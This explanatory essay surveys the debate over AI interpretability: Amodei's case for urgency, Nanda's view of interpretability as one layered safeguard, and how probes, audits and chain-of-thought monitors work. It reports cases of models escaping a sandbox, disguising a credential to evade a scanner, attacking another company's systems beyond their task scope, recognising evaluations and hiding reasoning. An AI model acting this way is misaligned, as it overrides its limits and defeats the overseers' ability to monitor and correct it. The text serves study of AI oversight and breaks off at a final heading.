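# The case for urgency in AI interpretability research

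## What interpretability is and how AI models are overseen today

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Most knowledge of AI models comes from giving them inputs and judging their outputs, whereas interpretability researchers study the numbers computed in between. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch at the centre of the current debate, tries to break a network into parts and explain how they produce behaviour. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that this work must mature before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Other researchers have since supported, qualified or rejected that argument. Their disagreement depends on why models are opaque and on how well developers can check them without looking inside.

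### Why a trained network is opaque

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network. It performs a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have improved the prediction, and adjusts the weight a little in that direction. This repeats an enormous number of times. Later stages of training reward helpful answers or finished tasks instead of good predictions, but they change the weights in much the same way.

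Developers choose a model's training data, the layout of its network and the rule for adjusting its weights, but they don't choose the individual weights. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers need only design the training process, and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Amodei describes these systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field. A food-delivery app, by contrast, lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function, and another programmer can find the lines of code. No such lines exist for the way a language model summarises a financial document.

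Even a developer who can see every weight in a model learns almost nothing from reading them, because the method they carry out may be unlike anything a person would have written. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network instead used a technique based on the Fourier transform, which turns numbers into combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues also note that some image models identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model seems competent until it is tested on photos of fish in the sea. Anthropic's interpretability team writes of the large models now in use, at the head of its collected papers, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really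 knows how they work internally".

### The parts researchers look for

As text passes through a model, each layer turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list that the network computes at one layer for one piece of text. The word "Dallas" might produce a list of several thousand numbers at a middle layer, and "Houston" might produce a similar list. A neuron is a unit of the network that supplies one number in such a list. In early image models, researchers found a neuron whose value rose when the picture contained a car.

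A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a concept a person can name. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for "genres of music that express discontent" in a language model. A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step of computation. Amodei explains that when a model is asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" triggers "Austin".

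A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect one property from a model's activations. For example, they might record the activations for a thousand true statements and a thousand false ones, find the direction that best separates the two groups, and check which side a new statement falls on. Steering means adding or subtracting a pattern in the activations to change what the model does. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the resulting "Golden Gate Claude" brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

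A probe can find only what its makers thought to look for, whereas researchers searching for features and circuits start from the network and try to work out what its parts do. Sharkey and colleagues also caution that probes detect correlations. If the false statements in the training set happened to be shorter than the true ones, a probe meant to detect lies may be measuring length. Steering gives a partial check on this, since a pattern that changes behaviour when amplified can at least influence that behaviour.

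### Superposition in two neurons

Most neurons in language models do not stand for one thing, which makes them inconvenient to study individually. Amodei describes the vast majority of those that Anthropic examined as an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using overlapping patterns.

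For example, suppose a network has two neurons and must keep track of three concepts, A, B and C. If we treat the values of the two neurons as coordinates on a sheet of paper, the network can assign each concept an arrow of length 1 from the centre, with 120 degrees between neighbouring arrows, so that A points to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). An active concept adds its arrow to the activation. To read a concept back, a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with that concept's arrow, which means it multiplies the first coordinates, multiplies the second coordinates, and adds the results. When A alone is active at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). The reading for A is then 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, the reading for B is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the reading for C is also −0.5.

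| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −0.5 readings are interference, a trace of one concept in the reading for another. They do no harm when only one concept is active, because networks commonly include a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, and after that step the first three rows are exactly right. When A and B are active together, each registers at half its true strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and the information is lost.

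How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often concepts are active at the same time. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more overlap on only about one in a hundred of the occasions when any is active, but if each is active half the time, they overlap on more than half of those occasions. Most concepts are rare, since few sentences concern Dallas or suspension bridges, so a network can add a third concept with only occasional errors. Real models have thousands of neurons in a layer, which leaves room for a great many arrows that barely interfere with one another.

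The table also shows why single neurons are hard to interpret. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, and a value of −0.5 there could indicate either B or C. Neuron 2 responds to both B and C. Each concept has its own direction, but A's runs along neuron 1 while B's and C's involve both neurons, so someone who studies one neuron at a time will miss the three directions. Researchers try to recover such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features, with only a few active at once.

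### How developers check models today

Developers rely mainly on black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. White-box methods use the model's internal numbers, such as its activations or weights, but don't necessarily require much understanding of them. For example, a probe can flag a property even if nobody knows how the network computed it. Developers use both kinds of method to assess alignment, which is how well a model's goals and behavior match what they intended. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the company's approaches as fixed evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing.

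The simplest check is a behavioural test, in which developers place the model in a situation and score what it does. The situation may be a single question or a long simulation run by other models. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's main test of this kind, the company runs 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of the tested model's actions, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 dimensions. Tests like these can measure how often a known fault appears and whether it is rarer than in the previous model.

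Tests cannot cover situations that nobody thought to simulate. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model was working on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, with instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Hannah Sheahan of OpenAI argues that some failures inevitably surface only when a model meets the full range of real use.

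A second weakness of behavioural tests is that a model may recognise them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence if the model would act differently elsewhere, and weakest when the suspected fault is deceit. Amodei compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a model of November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its behavioural audit. In 43% of them, the internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These figures come from a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.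 Without that estimate, readers do not know how far to discount the test results.

Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, can reveal intentions that are not apparent from its actions alone. For example, when a scanner blocked OpenAI's long-running model from using an access credential, the model split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and put them back together while its program ran. Each step might have passed inspection, but the model wrote explicitly in its reasoning that the purpose was to get round the scanner.

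This source of evidence depends on the model putting its reasoning into words that people can follow. According to Google DeepMind's alignment researchers in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, when a task is hard enough that a model has to write its reasoning out, the relevant information must be somewhere in the text, but people may not be able to understand it. In practice they usually can, because models learn from human writing and tend to reason in ordinary language. A model can do easier tasks without writing out its reasoning, and then the chain of thought doesn't reveal how it did them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a large group of researchers from competing laboratories, called the method a "new and fragile opportunity".

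Monitorability is the extent to which observers can detect a model's misbehaviour from its outputs and written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its chain of thought, as The Stack noted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI takes the trend seriously, but explains that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra was less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

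Before a release, some developers gather such evidence into an alignment audit, an investigation of whether a model has unwanted goals or tendencies. One Anthropic assessment draws on staff reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of use inside the company, a review of the training data and the behavioural audit. The assessment of Mythos 5.2 also includes attempts to escape a sandbox, testing by the UK's AI Security Institute and a white-box section (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An audit can reveal a fault that any single test would miss, and auditors can follow up on whatever looks odd, but an audit cannot establish that a model has no faults. To learn how much their methods miss, researchers run auditing games, in which one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and other teams try to find it.

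Anthropic is fairly open about its remaining doubts. The limitations section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibilities that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes, that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that relevant tendencies change suddenly as models grow. In the *System Card* (2026) for its Claude 5.1 models, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its assessment.

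Developers monitor models once they are in use. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's system, which starts with probes on the model's activations, followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent and further automated investigation, with people to respond. White-box methods are thus already part of everyday oversight, though only as detectors. Monitoring covers what a model does in real use rather than in simulations, and it can follow a whole chain of actions whose individual steps look harmless. After the incidents with its long-running model, OpenAI suspended access, built a monitor of this sort and replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones but still missed some actions, all of which the company judged minor. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to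 computing resources belonging to other employees.

Monitoring finds a fault once the model is already acting, which is tolerable for a stray post on a public website but much less so for irreversible harm. OpenAI addresses this in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) by expanding a model's deployment in stages, from sandboxed research to closely watched internal use and then to the public. This limits the damage from a failure someone notices, but a model that behaved well at every stage for the wrong reasons would still reach the public.

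Today's safeguards thus rely largely on observing what models do and write. The debate is about whether these checks will keep working as models improve, and whether researchers can learn to understand models' internals well enough, and soon enough, to strengthen them.

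## The argument that models must be understood before they become too powerful

Amodei thinks that nobody can stop AI progress but people can still steer it, and that one way to do so is to get interpretability working before models become overwhelmingly powerful. Otherwise, people will have to trust very capable systems based on how they have behaved so far.

He doesn't number his premises, but the argument rests on six claims:

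1. Many risks of AI arise because nobody understands how models work inside, or are harder to address for that reason.
2. A model's behaviour is poor evidence about whether the model is deceiving people.
3. Looking inside a model can supply better evidence.
4. Recent progress has made looking inside a realistic goal.
5. AI capabilities are advancing faster than interpretability.
6. Effort now can change which of the two matures first.

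### The case for each premise

Developers who can't explain why a model does something also can't predict what it will do in a new situation, so they struggle to rule out harmful behaviour. Amodei adds that opacity hides the size of the risk. The arguments that training might produce a deceitful or power-seeking model remain theoretical because nobody can look inside and check. He sympathises both with people who find these arguments compelling and with those who find them "laughably unconvincing". He worries about opacity in systems that will act with great autonomy and be central to the economy and national security. Opacity alone is not dangerous, and he notes that people understand economies, snowflakes and human brain development only in outline.

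Passing a behavioural test is weak evidence that a model is honest if deceptive models pass almost as often. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is deceptive, meaning that it behaves well only when someone may be watching. An honest model passes their tests 99% of the time, and a deceptive one, which usually recognises the tests, passes 95% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is deceptive is 0.1 × 0.95 divided by (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 9.6%, which is barely lower than the developers' original estimate.

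In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei gave some evidence that the problem is practical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested during some of Anthropic's pre-release evaluations. Anthropic's interpretability team also altered a test model's internal beliefs to make it think it was not being evaluated, and it then behaved worse, though Amodei doesn't say by how much. The experiment supports the idea that looking inside models helps, since the researchers could not have run it with prompts and outputs alone.

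Someone who understood a model's mechanism could in principle deduce what it would do in a situation that nobody can stage, such as a real chance to take control of a data centre. They could also find out whether the model believes what it is saying or is hiding what it can do. Amodei compares this to opening a clockwork watch that ticks normally but will break down next month. The analogy slightly overstates the field's current abilities, because a watchmaker knows what each gear does and what a worn one looks like, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model.

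The case that the field is tractable rests mostly on how fast it has recently progressed. For decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found that car-detecting neurons in image models relied on detecting wheels below the car. Superposition made language models harder to interpret, until sparse autoencoders offered a way to address it. Anthropic then found more than 30 million features in one commercial model, used another AI system to label them, and traced circuits that showed, for example, how a model plans ahead for a rhyme. Amodei points out that none of this was possible a year before his essay. He also concedes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, and that researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand. A sceptic can therefore accept these results and still doubt that the trend will continue.

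The essay forecasts that powerful AI could arrive within about two years and a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten. By January 2026 AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which Amodei said was already speeding up work on the next generation of models. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried...* (Huo, 2026) also thought that safety was falling behind, though they meant safety in general. Rapid progress in AI doesn't by itself establish that capabilities are advancing faster than interpretability, because better AI may speed up interpretability too, as the automatic labelling of features already does.

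Finally, Amodei thinks extra effort would help because much of the work resembles basic science and doesn't need an enormous computing budget, so academics and independent researchers can contribute. He also thinks an extra year or two, which he hopes to gain through chip export controls, could decide whether the method works by the time people need it. But he doesn't estimate how much faster the field would move with more people or money, and this premise is probably the least supported of the six.

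### Which conclusions need which premises

Someone can reject one of these premises and still accept some of Amodei's conclusions. The table separates four conclusions that are easy to confuse.

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| Understanding models would be valuable | Opacity contributes to risk (1); looking inside gives better evidence (3) |
| Interpretability research is a good investment | The same two, and the field is tractable (4) |
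| The research is urgent | All of the above, and capabilities are moving faster (5) and effort can change the order (6) |
| Deploying powerful AI without understanding it is reckless | Opacity contributes to risk (1); behaviour is poor evidence (2) |

The claim about deception matters most for the last conclusion. Someone who trusts behavioural tests could still want interpretability for other purposes, and even think it urgent, but would have less reason to fear a powerful model that had passed them.

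If interpretability instead turns out to be intractable, powerful AI would be no safer, and the remaining premises would support slowing AI down or finding other safeguards. Amodei resists a general slowdown because he believes it is impossible, since the recipe for powerful AI is simple, the rewards are huge, and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones stopped. This belief is an unstated seventh premise. A reader who thinks governments could agree to slow down might accept all six numbered claims and still prioritize a slowdown over interpretability.

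A more modest argument doesn't depend on how likely catastrophe is. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, mentions a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Reading models' internals is how people would notice a high danger in time, and it is one of the ways they would find out that the danger is low. But Henry accepts that the odds should affect how much society spends. Urgency is a claim about how much to spend and how soon, so this argument supports the claims in the table only as far as the second row.

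### The proposed "MRI for AI"

Amodei would like researchers to be able to scan a whole model, much as doctors use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to see inside the body. Unlike a probe, the scan would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, including tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, and flaws that let people "jailbreak" the model (trick it into ignoring its restrictions). It would also show the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses.

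Scans would alternate with training, as a doctor might scan a patient, prescribe a drug, and scan again to check progress. Suppose a scan showed that when a coding model reports that its program passed every check, it often represents that report internally as false. Developers might trace the habit to training tasks that rewarded confident reports, then correct those tasks and retrain. If a behavioural test then showed far fewer false reports, a second scan could help developers tell whether the model had become more honest or had just learned to make false reports where the test would not catch them. This works only if the scan remains an independent check, which is why Amodei advises against training models directly on their internal signals.

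Amodei expects scans like this to become a formal part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models. The closest thing to a trial in 2025 was an auditing game in which teams looked for a flaw planted in a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes. Several teams found the flaw, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. The game was useful practice, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find, whereas a routine scan would have to work on a model that might have none. Amodei also doesn't say that the teams needed the tools to find the flaw.

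By January 2026 Amodei could describe more specifically how interpretability might help correct models. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the values and character the company wants it to have. Interpretability would give "a window into whether that intended personality has taken hold", and the results would inform further training. The company had also begun to use interpretability in audits before release, looking for signs of deception, scheming, power-seeking and a tendency to act differently under evaluation, though its methods were still some way from reliably finding every such problem.

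### Why the evidence might come from inside

Amodei is sceptical that AI companies will slow down to address risk, even within democratic countries, because AI is so economically valuable. He thinks a slowdown would become "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. In April 2025, he thought that no such evidence existed and that interpretability was the most likely to provide a "smoking gun".

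A model's bad behaviour can usually be explained innocently. In many of the experiments where models lied, researchers had guided the models' training in a somewhat artificial way, and critics say such set-ups entrap the model. The misbehaviour seen in ordinary use looked to Amodei more like cheating on a test than a bid for power. If researchers could show from a model's internal computation that it was planning to deceive people to gain power, its behaviour would be much harder to dismiss as confusion.

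He later answered the charge of entrapment in *The Adolescence of Technology*, arguing that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers will recognise only in retrospect. He cites an experiment that used Anthropic's real training environments. Claude cheated on tasks after researchers told it not to, seemed to conclude that it was a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways.

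Events in 2026 suggest that damning evidence can also come from outside interpretability research. In July, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Behind the Curtain* that investigators read the written reasoning of one agent, which had recognised that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. OpenAI then slowed its most advanced training to put stronger security in place. The incident and the readable chain of thought served some of the purpose Amodei had expected interpretability to serve. They showed agents knowingly overstepping to finish a task, but they didn't supply the evidence Amodei had said was missing, which was evidence of a general intent to deceive for the sake of power.

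Even incomplete interpretability can produce evidence. Amodei says the race between interpretability and model intelligence is not "all-or-nothing", since each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems. To see how far this holds, we can return to the model with a 10% chance of being deceptive and compare scans that catch different shares of deceptive models but all wrongly flag 2% of honest ones.

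| Share of deceptive models the scan flags | Chance of deception if it flags the model | Chance of deception if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63% | 7% |
| 60% | 77% | 4% |
| 90% | 83% | 1% |

If even the weakest scan in the table flags a model, a 10% suspicion rises to 63%, whereas a clean result barely lowers it from 10%. Better scans mainly make a clean result more reassuring. Partial progress therefore helps researchers find strong evidence of misalignment well before it helps them declare a model safe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team takes a similar view in a post that Henry quotes. Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

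All of this depends on false alarms being rare. If the weakest scan flagged 20% of honest models instead of 2%, a flag would raise the suspicion only from 10% to 14%. The false alarm rate is difficult to measure without models that are known to be honest, and the purpose of the scan is to find out which models are honest.

### Benefits beyond catching deception

Amodei also gives reasons for interpretability that would hold even if no model ever deceived anyone. One is to prevent misuse, such as someone using a model to help build a biological weapon. Developers can filter a model's outputs, but there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, and at present developers can only discover them by trial. If they could see what dangerous knowledge a model contains and how prompts bring it out, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically. This would help mainly with models that stay on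 a company's own servers, because anyone who downloads a model's published weights can remove the safeguards.

Some applications also require better explanations of a model's decisions than anyone can now give. Mortgage lenders, for instance, must by law explain their assessments, so they can't use opaque models to make them. In other financial and safety-critical uses, the obstacle is that nobody can put limits on how badly a model might err. Amodei says Anthropic will try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability in industries that value explanations, and he invites competitors who don't want that to happen to invest in interpretability too. Lenders need to explain only one decision at a time, so interpretability could help them long before researchers can scan a whole model.

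AI has become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences without giving biologists much insight into the patterns it relies on. Amodei cites research suggesting that interpretability can help people understand these patterns. The benefit is mainly new knowledge about biology rather than safety.

His last example is the welfare of AI systems themselves. If researchers found that a model's computation resembled that of animal or human brains, he thinks this might be evidence that the model deserves moral consideration. If the computation turned out to be superficial pattern-matching, the model would seem unlikely to deserve it. People who took the possibility seriously enough to act on it could not rely on asking the model how it was, because developers might accidentally have trained it to pretend to be fine. Deception is hard to detect from behaviour for the same reason.

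These benefits make interpretability more valuable, and commercial demand might bring in money that safety concerns would not. But most of the benefits do little to show that interpretability must come before powerful AI, since a lender or a biologist who waits five more years for an explanation loses only five years of use. Preventing misuse is the exception, because the harm a malicious user can do grows with the model's abilities.

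### How the case has changed since 2025

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei presented interpretability as the second of four defences against AI systems that act against people's wishes. The others are better training, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and coordination across industry and society, including legislation. He was fairly optimistic that training a model's character would carry over to new situations, but he thought no one could be sure. Where humanity is at risk, he argued, developers should seek safety in several independent ways. Interpretability has a smaller place in this essay than in the one he devoted to it, but it serves the same purpose of checking whether training has worked.

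Views of how well people can oversee models without interpretability have changed. An earlier online essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, said that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing it directly, and that help from another model was sometimes useful only because the transcripts were long. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, wrote that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques, such as interpretability. VandeHei and Allen quoted the remark in the week that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It is a single sentence on social media, without data, but it comes from someone whose job is to find out where audits fail.

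In December, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (*Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey, 2026). The team said that this, together with OpenAI's similar report on Astra, "increases the urgency" of white-box monitoring. These reports make the argument against relying on behaviour less speculative. In 2025 Amodei asked readers to worry about a model that might hide its thoughts, but by late 2026 even an honest model could be hard to oversee because it did more of its thinking without writing anything down.

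The team has also changed its goals. Lindsey explains that it used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour as it happens and finding out why it occurred. So the people closest to Amodei's original programme agree that the need is urgent, and have responded by working on narrower tools than a full scan.

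Statements from other companies offer less direct support. Google DeepMind calls its open set of interpretability tools "a microscope" for seeing what models are thinking about. It hopes the tools will reveal discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state, which is close to Amodei's concern about deception. But a company could want such tools without believing that it is in a race to build them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote days before Astra's release that AI was becoming extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". VandeHei and Allen include both companies' statements in an article about the race to understand models, but Altman's is about AI's effects on the world, which even a full understanding of Astra's circuits might not reveal.

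### What Amodei does not claim

In a footnote to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei says he isn't claiming that interpretability is the only way to make AI safe, and Nanda later corrected a post that had implied otherwise. Amodei also thinks people can learn something from behavioural tests such as questioning a model, even about deceit, though he considers the answers unreliable.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that training can go wrong in many strange ways, which gives misalignment a real probability that developers should make significant sacrifices to reduce. The case for urgency needs only this claim, not the stronger one that first principles show misalignment to be inevitable, or even probable. He rejects the stronger claim because it treats a loose argument about incentives as proof.

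Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how powerful AI systems work, and says he would be very concerned about deploying them without "a better handle on interpretability". He doesn't say how much understanding would be enough. The closest he comes is Anthropic's goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems", and he doesn't make deployment depend on reaching it. He also doesn't promise that interpretability will be ready in time, ask governments to make scans compulsory yet, or propose that companies stop building powerful AI until they can explain every part of it.

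## The argument for partial understanding as one safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He still thinks the research is worth doing, but he doubts that it or any other kind of check can justify great confidence in a very capable model.

His essay is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He calls a safeguard highly reliable if it has roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He expects neither interpretability nor black-box methods to reach that standard on the field's present course, partly because people can rarely be that sure of any complex property of a complex system. Without such a safeguard, people could refrain from building superintelligence, hope that earlier AI systems find better methods, or deploy superintelligence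 anyway and "roll the dice".

### An unequal standard of proof

Nanda thinks the problems with interpretability tools are about as hard to solve as the problems with behavioural tests. He used to believe that people could establish whether a model is honest only by looking inside it, because a sophisticated deceptive model can say whatever people want to hear, but its internal computation would be much harder to fake. He now calls this argument an "isolated demand for rigor", which means holding one position to a strict standard but not its rival. Someone who rejects behavioural tests because a clever model could pass them should also ask how an interpretability tool could fail.

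The objection only partly applies to Amodei. A tool could meet Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most problems while missing far more than one in a thousand. The objection is also compatible with Amodei's premise that looking inside a model gives better evidence, as long as "better" doesn't mean conclusive. But it does count against the hope that a clean scan alone could justify trusting a very powerful model.

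### Six reasons for doubt

Current tools miss some of what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activations from the features it has found, but the result never quite matches the original. Some of the mismatch is meaningful, because larger autoencoders find new concepts in what smaller ones left over. Researchers can also misread the features they find, or explain only a fraction of what the model does.

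Interpretability researchers also have no known correct explanations to check theirs against. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and the standard statistics of the time picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers have the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal experiments can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper proposes testing each explanation against definite alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. This would weed out many false findings, but researchers would still have no correct explanation to compare the remaining ones with.

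Even an experiment that changes a model's behaviour as predicted can mislead researchers. Nanda gave an example to Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025. Researchers had edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and when someone asked how to get there, it gave train directions to Rome. The same result would follow whether the edit had replaced the original fact or left it in place and overridden it with stronger associations with Rome. Later work found signs that the fact had been overridden. When a user wrote "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model answered Rome. The difference matters if a developer wants to publish a model with no knowledge of biological weapons, because suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover than deleted knowledge is to recreate.

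Models also seem to contain both tidy structure and what Nanda calls a "long tail" of special cases and half-learned habits. A model might, for instance, have a general method for adding numbers, some memorised sums, and a crude rule that misfires on numbers that look like dates. Researchers have had most of their successes with the tidy structure. Nanda guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are also part of it. If he is right, the long tail makes it harder to predict a model's mistakes but interferes less with detecting deception.

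Proving that a model has no deceptive mechanism is harder than finding one, because researchers would have to rule out every place where it could be. Nanda asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. Even 99.99% would not be reassuring in itself, because the deception could be in the part they don't understand. Wiblin pointed out to him that a new model might also deceive in a different way from the older models on which researchers learned to recognise deception. Of the six difficulties, this is the one that gradually improving tools are least likely to solve.

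Most of the field's best results come from toy models or outdated language models. Nanda thinks interpretability can be scaled up, but only with a lot of help from AI, which introduces its own errors. If a model labelled 30 million features with 95% accuracy, 1.5 million labels would be wrong, and nobody would know which ones.

Finally, a capable model might learn to hide what it is doing from researchers' tools. Nanda told Wiblin that he thinks this is possible but very difficult. He said that if he were locked in a room planning an escape, he would find it much harder to evade a good brain scan than someone reading his notebook over his shoulder. Models also get little feedback on whether they have evaded a tool. Training a model not to trigger a deception probe would provide that feedback, and the model might then stop deceiving, or it might continue but represent deception in a form the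 probe can't detect.

These reasons are a forecast about future research, and Nanda says he isn't very confident in it. They also cast doubt only on whether researchers can build a highly reliable tool, not on whether they can build one that catches half of all deceptive models.

### What imperfect tools can do

Wiblin summarises Nanda's shift on interpretability as going from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda wants developers to layer several safeguards, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places.

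A probe makes a good first layer because it reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it takes almost no extra compute. Suppose a company's model has a million conversations a day, and in 100 of them someone is seeking help with a weapon. A probe flags 95 of those 100, along with 1% of the harmless conversations. A slower, more expensive model then needs to read only about 10,000 conversations, or 1% of the total. The five dangerous conversations the probe missed never reach the second model, so this arrangement saves money but doesn't catch anything the second model would have missed on its own.

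To catch more harmful actions, the company has to let either check raise the alarm, and the benefit then depends on whether the two fail in different cases. Suppose a monitor that reads the chain of thought misses 10 of every 100 harmful actions. If a probe misses 40 of every 100 but its failures are unrelated to the monitor's, it will catch six of the monitor's ten misses, leaving four. A second chain-of-thought monitor as good as the first might miss nine of the same ten. Nanda therefore thinks interpretability adds value even when it is less accurate than the alternatives, as long as it has some signal and its errors are not closely correlated with theirs. Letting either check raise the alarm also produces more false alarms, since each check adds its own.

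The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates both the strength of chain-of-thought monitoring and the need for a second method. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI reported that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, had it been running. But METR, an outside evaluation group, found small-scale tampering by the agents in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A monitor that reads activations would not depend on those transcripts being accurate. Neither report mentions anyone examining the model's internals.

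Interpretability may also strengthen behavioural tests. Developers can force a model to start an answer with words such as "my secret plan is" and see how it continues. The model might still suppress the truth, and Nanda suggests that researchers could use its internals to prevent that. They could also check whether a model is passing a test only because it has recognised that it is being tested, or is deliberately underperforming.

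Nanda is particularly hopeful about debugging strange behaviour. If a model put a security hole in important code, its developers would need to know whether it had made a mistake or was sabotaging them. Interpretability tools can suggest explanations that nobody had considered, and researchers can test these by other means, so they don't need to trust the tools fully. Innocent explanations are useful too. Nanda told Wiblin that he wants DeepMind's safety team to tell decision-makers when a demonstration is less alarming than it looks, so that they will believe the team's real warnings.

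Nanda thinks such uses would justify investment even if interpretability did nothing to make superintelligence safer, because weaker systems could still be very dangerous and should be easier to check. But he doesn't think interpretability is the obvious priority for those systems, and he expects chain-of-thought monitoring to offer easier gains. He also told Wiblin that interpretability probably attracts too many researchers relative to other safety work, and that someone with no strong preference should probably choose a more neglected field.

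### If AI does the research

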